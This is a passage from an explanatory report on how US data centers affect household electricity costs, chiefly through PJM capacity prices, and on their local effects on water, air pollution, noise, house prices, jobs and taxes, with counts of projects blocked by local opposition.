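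Data centers may raise household bills most by pushing up wholesale power prices, an effect that technology companies' pledges to pay for their own power don't clearly cover. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled Texas and attributed 68% of the increase in household costs to wholesale prices and 32% to new transmission lines.

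Some grid operators also pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. They buy this capacity in a separate auction, often years ahead, based on a forecast of demand. A higher forecast can raise the price of all the capacity, including the share needed to serve households.

Regulated utilities recover the cost of new lines and substations, plus a profit, from their customers over decades. In many states they recover the cost of power plants the same way. Regulators divide the total among households, businesses and industry, often by each group's share of peak demand. If a utility builds a line for one campus and adds the cost to the shared total, households pay part of it. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that this is risky with data centers because the utility spends much of the money before it knows how much power the campus will use or how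 long it will stay.

Extra sales can also lower bills. Suppose a 250 MW data center adds $200 million a year to a utility's costs and pays the utility $240 million. The remaining $40 million helps pay for existing wires and power plants. If the utility's other customers use 10 million megawatt-hours a year, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month saves about $3.60 a month. But if the data center adds $300 million in costs and still pays $240 million, the household pays about $5.40 more a month.

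New power plants can eventually bring wholesale prices back down too. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that lasting growth in demand lowers average prices if the extra power costs less than the current average and nothing prevents companies from building enough plants. In PJM, obstacles currently prevent companies from building enough plants.

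### The jump in PJM's capacity price

PJM, which coordinates the grid for 67 million people, announced the results of its latest capacity auction on July 14, 2026. The auction covers June 2028 to May 2029. The price is in dollars per megawatt per day, which is hard to relate to a power bill.

A household that uses 900 kWh a month draws about 1.2 kilowatts on average. Its demand at the grid's peak might be twice that, the ratio Zhou and colleagues used for Texas. It would then need roughly 2.5 kilowatts of capacity. The table applies that figure to the prices in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

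| Year, June to May | Price per megawatt per day | Monthly cost of 2.5 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | $13 |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $21 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $25 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $25 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $25 |
| 2028/29, simulated without the price cap | $554.72 | $42 |

The big increase reached customers in June 2025, and the newest auction keeps the price near that level. The 2024/25 price was unusually low, so comparing today's price with it exaggerates the change. The price averaged about $85 over the seven years up to then. At that price, the same household would have paid $6.50 a month.

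Data centers are only part of the reason for the increase. PJM also adopted stricter rules for judging how much each power plant can be relied on, beginning with the 2025/26 auction, and some older plants have closed. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, which independently monitors PJM's markets, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the newest auction's $16.4 billion. He put their share over the last four auctions at 46%.

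Taking 38% of the household's $25 gives about $9.40 a month. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because part of the $6.3 billion is for capacity that data centers will use and pay for themselves. PJM (2026) also noted that some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts, so they don't pay the auction price for all their capacity.

PJM and the region's governors agreed on the price cap to protect customers, and without it the auction would have cost $13.3 billion more. The cap lowers the price more with data centers in the market than it would without them, so the monitor's 38% understates how much they would add without a cap.

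PJM's forecast for an earlier auction suggests the household calculation is about right. According to Energy Central, PJM expected the July 2025 auction to raise some customers' bills by 1.5% to 5%. That auction raised the price from $269.92 to $329.17, which would add $4.50 a month for the household in the table, or 3% of a $150 bill.

Capacity is also a fairly small part of what customers pay. It made up about 16% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5% in 2024, Utility Dive reported. Data centers can also raise energy prices and transmission charges, which the $9.40 figure doesn't include.

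High capacity prices are supposed to encourage companies to build power plants, but customers are now paying much more without getting much new supply. The newest auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, and PJM was 6,831 MW short of the amount it considers reliable. One reason is that PJM held the auction just 23 months before the power was needed, too late to start planning most plants. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) adds that investors are wary because they don't know how many data centers will be built or how PJM will change its rules.

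### Paying for data centers that may never open

Most of the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers comes from forecasts. In the auction for 2027/28, it attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, about $6.2 billion of that to ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that speculative forecasts raised the price by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised it by 4%.

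All capacity in three auctions cost roughly $47 billion, and the monitor attributed $21.3 billion of that to forecast growth in data centers. The association's headline overstates the effect by saying that unbuilt data centers cost customers $47 billion over three years.

A demand forecast can raise bills even if it turns out to be wrong. If PJM buys capacity for a data center that never opens, other customers have to pay that data center's share.

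Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put more of the blame on PJM. They reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy and estimated that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells its own energy model, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's. Their estimate and the monitor's could both be right, since removing the data centers from the forecast and correcting the model could each lower the price. The two savings may overlap, so adding them could count some of the money twice.

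In June, Monitoring Analytics (2026) proposed taking all forecast data centers out of the main auction. New data centers would have to bring their own generation or buy it through a separate "backstop" auction. Any that opened without new generation would have to accept power cuts when supply was short. This would protect households from paying for bad forecasts, and the risk of cuts would give developers a reason to finance new plants.

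PJM submitted its own plan for a backstop auction to federal regulators, but said it would work only if states protected their retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to delay its next main auction, due in December, until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could needlessly cost customers billions of dollars (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

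### Why prices held steady in other places

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have smaller price increases. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, notes that PJM was an exception.

Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota all added large industrial users and data centers while their electricity prices fell when adjusted for inflation. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University says this happened because cheap wind and solar power met the new demand for less than the existing average cost, and because the new customers helped pay for the existing grid.

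A comparison like this can't prove that data centers kept prices down, because developers look for places with cheap power. California also makes states with many data centers look better, because it added relatively few and had some of the largest price increases for unrelated reasons, mainly the cost of wildfires.

Watten and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices by using a 1947 plan for the interstate highways. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which often follow those highways, so states with more miles of planned highway tended to get more data centers. The plan itself should have little to do with today's electricity prices. After adjusting for population, economic output and region, the researchers estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. The uncertainty was large, with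 a plausible range from 1.4% to 12.1%.

The effect was about half as large for 2019 to 2024. The paper says data center growth in those years cut the average household's rates by 6%, but that figure is based on the estimate for the whole decade. The 2019 to 2024 estimate gives a reduction of less than 3%. Simpler comparisons showed almost no effect. Two of the researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities, and utilities benefit from selling more power.

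The study is good evidence that data centers did not noticeably raise prices in the states that hosted them before 2025. It is weaker evidence that they lowered prices, because a state with more highways may differ from its neighbors in other ways that affect power costs. E3 also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found rates rose slightly on average in some counties after their first data center arrived.

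Comparing states also misses any price increase that data centers cause across PJM. Virginia's rates rose by about the national average through 2024, even though it has more data centers than any other state and they use over 20% of its electricity. But Virginia now shares PJM's capacity market with New Jersey and Ohio, so if its data centers raise the price in all three states, comparing Virginia with New Jersey won't reveal the increase. Watten and colleagues looked for effects on neighboring states, but their highway method was too weak to measure them reliably.

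Timing explains much of the remaining disagreement. Data centers helped pay for idle power plants when PJM had capacity to spare. For 2024/25, it had 20.4% more capacity than it expected to need at the peak, above its target of 17.7%. For 2028/29 it has only 14.7% more, against a target of 20%, so data centers now compete with households for scarce capacity.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) draws on data through 2025. Average US electricity prices rose 2.6% after inflation that year and were 3% higher than in 2019, according to Utility Dive. Nearly all of the increase since 2019 therefore came in 2025.

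Data centers are one of several causes of that increase. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google's charitable arm helped fund, also lists grid repairs, extreme weather and natural gas prices. Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes that wind and solar costs have stopped falling and that federal tax credits for them are ending early. Both changes make it harder to repeat what happened in Nebraska.

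Texas could be the next place where data centers raise bills. Zhou and colleagues modeled 371 announced projects there, with a total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. In the model, the projects added 1.64 cents per kWh to household costs from May to October, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kWh. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the weather. Many of the projects may never open, but with only a quarter of the demand, wholesale prices in the model still rose about 60% as much.

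Where developers build also matters. Without new plants or lines, 5 GW of data centers in Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over the season. The same data centers near Childress, a small town in northwest Texas with weaker connections to the grid, left more than 500 times as much unmet. When companies could build gas plants next to their data centers, household costs rose by 0.92 cents instead of 1.64.

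### What a large-load tariff can protect

Under a large-load tariff, a data center signs a long contract for a certain amount of power and pays for most of that power even if it goes unused. The data center may also have to provide a deposit or another financial guarantee, and pay an exit fee if it leaves early.

AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes the data centers around Columbus, has had such a tariff since 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve for up to 12 years, including up to four years to build up to full use. A company that reserves 100 MW and uses only 30 MW still pays for 85 MW. Companies must also show that they can afford the project, and they must pay an exit fee if they cancel.

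Requests to AEP Ohio for data center power quickly fell from more than 30 GW before the tariff took effect to about 13 GW afterward. Developers had apparently asked for a lot of power that they weren't prepared to pay for. Fewer speculative requests should lead to better forecasts and fewer unnecessary power lines. There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much the tariff has saved households.

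But the tariff covers only AEP Ohio's wires, since the utility doesn't own the power plants that serve its customers. The tariff doesn't stop a data center in Columbus from raising the capacity price that every household in PJM pays. Virginia's new rate class for very large customers of Dominion Energy, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require minimum payments for generation, because Dominion owns power plants.

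Zhou and colleagues' results for Texas suggest that a tariff on wires alone would leave most of the increase in household power prices in place. Under the usual rules, data centers would pay about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion a year for new transmission, and household prices would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh. If data centers paid none of the transmission cost, the increase would be 1.87 cents. If they paid all of it, households would still pay 1.12 cents more, or about $10 a month, because of higher wholesale prices.

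Contract length is another limit. A transmission line may take about 40 years to pay off, so if a data center closes when a 12-year contract ends, other customers are left with much of the cost. A longer contract would protect them better, but few companies know how much computing they will need in 2060.

### The data that would settle the dispute

Regulators could settle part of the argument by publishing what each large data center pays its utility and what the utility spends to serve it. Companies often keep their contracts confidential, but state commissions can usually see them. If the payments exceed the costs year after year, the data center is helping other customers pay for the grid.

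Those records wouldn't capture the effect on wholesale prices. Comparing regions is difficult because the country has only a few large power markets, each with its own rules and fuel costs. A better method is to rerun an auction with the same offers from power plants but without the data centers, as the monitor does. PJM could let outside researchers repeat the calculation with and without the price cap, and with different forecasts. It could remove the plant owners' names from the offers to protect the owners.

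Researchers will also be able to check the forecasts soon. PJM's 2027/28 year begins on June 1, 2027, and about $6.2 billion of its capacity cost comes from forecast demand at data centers that had not been built when the monitor reported in January 2026. By the summer of 2028, meter readings will show how much power those data centers used at the peak, and how much of the capacity customers bought was for data centers that had not been built by then.

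## What a data center does to the place around it

A large data center can bring a town a lot of tax revenue but usually brings few permanent jobs. The harm to neighbors depends mostly on how the operator cools the building and where its power comes from. There are good measurements of water withdrawals, county tax revenue, and air pollution at one site in Mississippi. Almost nobody has published measurements of noise, and most job figures are forecasts.

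### Water

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the data center gets rid of in two steps. First, air or a loop of liquid carries the heat away from the servers. The loop reuses the same liquid, so it needs little water. Then the building releases the heat outdoors. Some data centers do this by evaporating water in cooling towers, while others use dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator and consume no water.

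Developers who promise "closed-loop" cooling may be referring only to the first step of the cooling process. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a data center in Indiana that recirculates its water but has still reserved 8 million gallons a day, because it will evaporate water outdoors in the hottest weather.

Companies report that data centers cooled by evaporating water can use 25% to 35% less power than air-cooled ones, especially in summer, when the grid is under the most strain. A town that insists on air cooling protects its water supply but increases demand for power.

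*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) has the best figures on how much water data centers withdraw. It covers 65 sites around the world, with data mainly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, and individual sites ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million.

Industry groups say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, citing a 2024 study by Virginia's legislative auditors. In Cooley and Shimabuku's sample, 91% of data centers used more than the average large office, which withdraws 18,000 gallons a day. The two findings probably differ because the sample came mostly from the biggest technology companies. The office figure dates from a 2012 survey. The companies also didn't disclose how large each site was, so nobody can use these data to predict how much water a campus of a given size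 will need.

Data centers also use water indirectly, because the gas, coal and nuclear plants that help power them evaporate water for cooling. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centers consumed 17.4 billion gallons directly in 2023 and that generating their power consumed another 211 billion. The total is less than 1% of the water the country consumes, according to *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. ITIF argues that the indirect figure may be too high because it ignores companies' contracts for wind and solar power, which need little water.

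Data centers can strain a town's water supply even though they use a small share of the nation's water. The country has about 50,000 separate community water systems, and moving water long distances between them is rarely practical. Each system has to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, when a data center may need six times its daily average or more. On such a day, the median site in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample would need about 730,000 gallons. Systems serving between 3,301 and 10,000 people had an average of 680,000 gallons a day to spare in 2006, when the federal government last surveyed them. A data center with ordinary annual water use could therefore take all of a small town's spare capacity on the hottest day of the year.

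A company asked for 6 million gallons of water a day for a data center in Newton County, Georgia, where a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water." A data center proposed in the desert in Imperial County, California, could use an average of about 712,000 gallons a day.

A developer can pay for more water capacity. Han and colleagues report that in one Wisconsin town, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer over $100 million. But construction is slow, and the Indiana site won't have its full 8 million gallons until 2031. Nor do more pipes and treatment plants create more water. A typical data center evaporates about three-quarters of the water it withdraws, while customers of public water systems as a whole consume about 12% and return the rest.

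The most important number for a council deciding on a project is the maximum amount of water the data center may take in a single day. Companies rarely publish it. They usually give an annual total, which can look small even when peak daily use is more than the town can supply.

### Air pollution in Southaven

Some developers bring their own gas turbines when they can't get a grid connection soon enough. Plans for gas plants that would directly power US data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. The best-documented case is in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis, where turbines power the Colossus 2 data center of Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements of the pollution and traces the site's permit history.

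On July 29, 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that portable turbines staying less than 12 months counted as mobile sources and needed no power plant permit. The first arrived in August. By May 2026 the turbines could generate about 1.5 GW, roughly as much as the largest American nuclear reactor. By July they could generate about 1.8 GW.

In March 2026 the state also issued a permit for a permanent gas plant on the same site. That plant must continuously monitor its nitrogen oxides and use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which turns most of them into nitrogen and water. The state required neither for the temporary turbines. In a July 30 order, it barred more temporary turbines and set deadlines for removing those already there. Under a September amendment, most of the turbines without SCR must be removed between March and July 2027, nearly two years after the first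 ones arrived. The order doesn't cap the temporary turbines' total emissions.

Between April and July 2026, nitrogen dioxide levels within 5 kilometers of the turbines were about 49% higher than their average for the same months of the previous two years. Qiang and colleagues checked 656 urban locations across the country and found no increase as unusual in any year since 2020. The pollution grew as the company added turbines, and it spread downwind. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

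About 116,000 people live in the area where nitrogen dioxide rose most. Three-quarters of them are Black, and two-thirds live in Tennessee, whose regulators had no say over the turbines. The nearest official monitor for the gas is 25 kilometers away, outside the affected area.

The satellite evidence that the turbines polluted the air is very strong. But satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so they don't show exactly how much people breathe. The estimate of health damage is less certain. Qiang and colleagues calculated emissions based on the types of turbine and how much they ran, then used a model to estimate that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year. With a newer study of how particles affect death rates, the estimate would be 8.5. Neither estimate accounts for childhood asthma or the effects of ozone.

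The turbines' nitrogen oxides do 3.6 times as much damage per unit of electricity as those from the regional grid. When sulfur dioxide and soot are included, the turbines and the grid do about equal damage, because the grid still burns coal. Fitting every turbine with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust, would make the site cleaner than the grid.

From April to July, the turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78% of the site's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths, but on a new turbine the equipment takes nine or ten years to prevent enough harm to justify its cost. A state that approves each turbine for one year and counts only harm to its own residents has little reason to require it. The operator can then move the turbines to another site,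 where they can go on polluting.

### Diesel generators

Most data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts and test them regularly. *Air Quality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions Assessment of Data Centers in Texas* (2025) estimates that ten large generators, each running 100 hours a year, would emit 12 metric tons of nitrogen oxides. A 1.5 GW campus with full diesel backup would need 600 generators of that size, and testing them for the same number of hours would emit 720 tons a year. The Southaven turbines emit about 1,900 tons a year.

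The true number is probably much lower. Monthly tests would have to last more than eight hours each to reach 100 hours, and operators have no obvious reason to run them that long.

Permits for data centers in Northern Virginia allow a combined 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a year, according to *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025). This is a legal limit, so opponents who quote such a figure as actual pollution are overstating it. Emissions would approach the limit only if the backup generators ran far more than they normally do, for example during a long blackout, which would expose people living nearby to more pollution than usual.

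### Noise

In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, residents allege that a low hum from a Microsoft data center is a nuisance and lowers the value of their homes. Freedman (2026) reports in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* that the hum is hard to measure. Elsewhere, residents blame a constant low-frequency vibration for harming their health and their houses, according to The Star's *The cloud has sound* (2026). There seems to be no published survey of noise levels around American data centers, so it's unclear how common these problems are or how far from the centers they occur.

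Part of the difficulty is that many local noise limits use A-weighted decibels, or dBA, which discount low-pitched sounds because human ears are less sensitive to them. At 63 hertz, a deep hum, the discount is 26 decibels. If a row of cooling fans produced a 75-decibel hum at that pitch, a meter set to dBA would read 49, and the data center would comply with a limit of 55.

Low sounds also travel far. Sound from a single source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a hum of 75 decibels at 200 feet would be about 51 at 3,200 feet, more than half a mile away. A person could still hear it on a quiet night. Walls, hills and wind change the result, and a campus with hundreds of fans is more complicated, but a data center can plausibly obey a noise ordinance and still keep people awake.

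Long-term exposure to traffic noise disturbs sleep and is associated with heart disease. It is much less clear whether the hum of a data center has the same effects, because most of the evidence is neighbors' own accounts. A town could get better evidence cheaply by measuring low-pitched sound at the nearest homes at night, before construction and again after the data center opens.

### House prices

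Supporters often cite a study described in the Schar School of Policy and Government's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). It found that houses closer to data centers in Northern Virginia had higher prices. The data centers didn't necessarily raise those prices, since developers and home buyers may both want land near highways, jobs and good infrastructure.

*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton student's thesis, uses a better method. It compares homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a new data center with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after the center was completed. Prices barely changed on average, but medium and large data centers lowered them by 1.3% to 1.8%, or roughly $5,000 to $7,000 on a $400,000 house. Rents near those sites also fell.

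The average may understate the loss for the closest neighbors. A 1.5-mile circle covers about seven square miles, so it includes homes across the road and others whose owners can't see or hear the building. Prices may also fall when a developer announces a project, years before it opens.

*Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found larger increases in housing prices in counties where data centers expanded more. Homeowners a few miles from a data center may gain while the nearest ones lose, and renters in the county pay more. The National Association of REALTORS' county-level report, *Is there a data center effect on real estate*, found no sign of weaker housing markets where data centers were common, but concluded that the effect varies by market.

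These studies provide little evidence about the places where many of the protests are happening. About 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, while more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to a Pew analysis that Cooley and Shimabuku cite. A house bought for its view of farmland could easily lose more value than one in a Virginia suburb that already had office parks.

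### Jobs

A typical project employs many people for a year or two and far fewer afterward. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* cites a case study with about 1,700 local construction jobs for 18 to 24 months, followed by nearly 160 permanent jobs with an average salary of about $50,000.

Developers' job forecasts are often larger because they include jobs outside the data center. Consultants start with the people who will build and run it, then add jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by all these workers' spending. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that the totals depend on assumptions about how much of the money stays in the area. The totals are also gross figures, so an electrician who leaves a hospital project to work on a data center is counted as a new job.

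Studying counties after data centers arrive is a better test, but it is difficult because companies may choose places that were about to grow anyway. Alvarez and colleagues tried to get around this by predicting data center locations from older county features, including distance from major fiber-optic lines and the college-educated urban population in 1980. They found that when a county's total data center revenue grew about 2.7-fold, employment rose an extra 3.9% between 1995 and 2020.

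The 3.9% increase is shaky. It fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant when counties were compared only with others in the same state, and the effect on construction employment almost disappeared. Data-processing jobs clearly increased, by 25% to 29%, but they make up less than 1% of a county's jobs, so nearly all of the 3.9% would have to come from other businesses. Data centers may attract those businesses, but counties with many college graduates in 1980 also grew for reasons unrelated to data centers.

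In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replaced that method with one based on old railroad routes and access points to the fiber network. They still found gains in total employment, and construction gains that were stronger in the short run. So a data center probably brings some lasting benefit to a county's job market, though the size of that benefit is uncertain. The figures also cover 1995 to 2020, before the huge AI campuses that people are now protesting.

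### Tax revenue in Loudoun County

*Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that Loudoun County expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centers this year. That is about $3,000 for each of the county's roughly 440,000 residents. Data centers supply 45% of all local taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). Potomac Local reports that data center revenue in neighboring Prince William County is projected to reach $549.7 million in the 2027 fiscal year, up from about $52 million in 2020.

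These figures come from county budgets and are among the most reliable in the dispute. *Data Centers Can Strengthen Local Budgets & Economies*, a leaflet supporting data centers, goes further and says Loudoun gets $26 in tax for every $1 it spends on services for them. That ratio depends on how the county divides up the cost of things like roads and fire stations. But even if the true ratio is half as high, the county still collects $13 for every $1 it spends.

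Homeowners' tax bills can rise even in a county with data centers. Loudoun County kept its property tax rate unchanged for 2026, but the average homeowner's bill was due to rise by about $141 because home values had risen, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. Without data centers, the county would have needed a much higher rate or a smaller budget.

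The bigger concern is that Loudoun depends on data center taxes. It taxes the computers as well as the buildings, and computers lose value quickly, so revenue will fall unless companies keep replacing them. A 10% fall in that revenue would cost the county $130 million a year. The county has a stabilization fund for this risk, but Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026) reports that it already faces a future of slowing data center revenue.

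A rural county with a single campus is unlikely to repeat the success of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers.

### What tax exemptions cost

Loudoun's revenue depends partly on a state tax break. Virginia doesn't charge sales tax on data centers' equipment, which saved the companies $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. State auditors estimated that each dollar of lost revenue brought back 48 cents, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That would put Virginia's net loss that year at about $480 million. Residents of counties without data centers share that cost but get none of Loudoun's property tax.

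Opponents told Sowers that the exemptions now cost much more than data centers pay in property tax. Loudoun and Prince William together expect about $1.85 billion a year from that tax, so the claim can be true statewide only if the exemption has at least doubled since 2023. That is possible because the industry has grown very fast, but the 2023 figures don't support the claim.

Georgia's exemption did worse, costing $474.2 million in state tax and bringing back $41.5 million, or about 9 cents per dollar, according to an audit by the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025). The audit credits the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 permanent ones, at a net cost of $42,646 per job. That figure counts temporary and permanent jobs equally. Dividing the net cost by the permanent jobs alone gives about $264,000 per job.

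Whether a tax exemption is worthwhile depends largely on how many data centers would have come without it, because a state gains nothing by waiving tax on a building it would have had anyway. The full study, published by the State of Georgia, estimated that 70% of the construction would have happened without the exemption. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a statistical model using 34 data centers in Georgia and data from other states. The exemption will cost Georgia more than $700 million a year from 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026).

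### Abilene's tax deal in numbers

The city of Abilene, Texas, gave OpenAI's Stargate site an 85% tax abatement in return for a promised $3.5 billion in investment and about 357 jobs, or almost $10 million of investment per job. Most of the protests have been elsewhere.

If the site used evaporation to cool all 900 MW of its computing equipment, it would need 4.5 to 22.5 million gallons of water on its hottest days, based on Han and colleagues' estimate for a 100 MW data center. With dry coolers, it would need almost none. Gas turbines at a data center campus in the city have selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions. Tests found that they emit less than a twentieth as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as the turbines in Southaven that lack emission controls.

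The cost of the abatement depends on the tax rate and the property's value. At a rate of 1%, the company would normally owe $35 million a year on $3.5 billion of property. With the abatement, it would pay $5.25 million, and the public would give up $29.75 million, or about $83,000 a year for each permanent job.

| Abilene, assuming a 1% property tax | Amount |
|---|---|
| Promised investment | $3.5 billion |
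| Permanent jobs | 357 |
| Tax paid each year | $5.25 million |
| Tax waived each year | $29.75 million |
| Tax waived per permanent job each year | $83,000 |

Texas also exempts data center equipment from its 6.25% sales tax. If half of the $3.5 billion were spent on exempt equipment, the state would give up another $109 million, a one-time cost of about $306,000 per job.

All of these amounts could be much too low. An investment of $3.5 billion is less than $4 million per megawatt, while AI chips alone cost tens of millions of dollars per megawatt. If the tenant's chips are taxable and the abatement covers them, both the tax paid and the tax waived would be several times higher. The chips lose value every year, though, which would reduce both.

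City officials would object that if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere, Abilene gains $5.25 million a year that it would never have had. The $29.75 million is a loss only if the developer would have come anyway, in which case the city has given up most of its tax for nothing.

With an 85% abatement, the city keeps 15% of the tax. On property tax alone, the deal pays off only if there was less than a 15% chance that the developer would have come without it. With a 50% abatement, that chance would have to be below 50%. Georgia's estimate of 70% suggests that such generous deals are usually a mistake, although a developer can move to the next town much more easily than to another state. A council has to guess how likely the developer is to go elsewhere, and the developer benefits from exaggerating that likelihood.

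## Whether the protests change what gets built

Local opposition has stopped dozens of proposed data centers since the start of 2025 and changed the plans for others, but it has barely reduced the computing capacity the country will add in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects local moratoriums to delay about 2.3 GW of data centers, compared with 38 GW due to open in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Opponents could have a much larger effect on the capacity added in 2028, because developers haven't started building most of that year's data centers.

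### What Data Center Watch counts

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. The value of blocked or delayed projects in all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026).

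The second quarter was quieter. Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion, and the number of groups rose only to 843, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The 45 projects still amounted to more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter.

Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company, and sells its findings. Its *Q2 2025 Update* cost $2,500. Only buyers get the project-level data for early 2026, so others can't check the count project by project. Companies have more reason to buy a report on political risk when the risk looks high, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

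The total also combines blocked projects, which will never open, with delayed projects, which may only open late. An early Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed $46 billion over about two years. If the proportions were the same in the first quarter of 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion was blocked. The free summaries also don't make clear whether a project delayed in one quarter and blocked in the next would appear in both totals.

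The dollar values are even harder to interpret. They presumably come from developers' announcements, which can be speculative. Some announcements include the cost of the chips, while others cover little more than the buildings. Project Jupiter's $165 billion is more than Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025, so adding or leaving out a single project could double a quarter's figure. Egan reported that Industrial Info Resources, another firm that tracks projects, valued 112 canceled or delayed data centers at about $58 billion in late 2025. That is roughly $0.5 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion each in Data Center Watch's first-quarter count.

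Counts of cancellations alone are smaller but more meaningful. Heatmap found that local opposition ended two projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). The 25 projects ended in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW. None of them were in Texas, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*.

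The newest count, by Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Relae valued the 16 at $64 billion. A summary line in Johnson (2026), *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, gives only $271 million for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024, presumably a slip for $271 billion.

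| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, in Uptime Intelligence and CRE Daily | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | At least 4.7 GW |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

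Relae leaves out delays, so the drop from 75 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition faded. Both trackers that count only cancellations found a steep increase from one year to the next.

### A withdrawn project in North Carolina

A data center's cancellation can have several causes. The development firm Natelli Investments wanted to build a 250 MW data center, with six buildings about 70 feet tall, on about 190 acres in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents organized petitions and protests and spoke at public meetings about water, air quality and costs. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that when a utility improves its infrastructure, the cost goes "to the people, the consumers of the utility."

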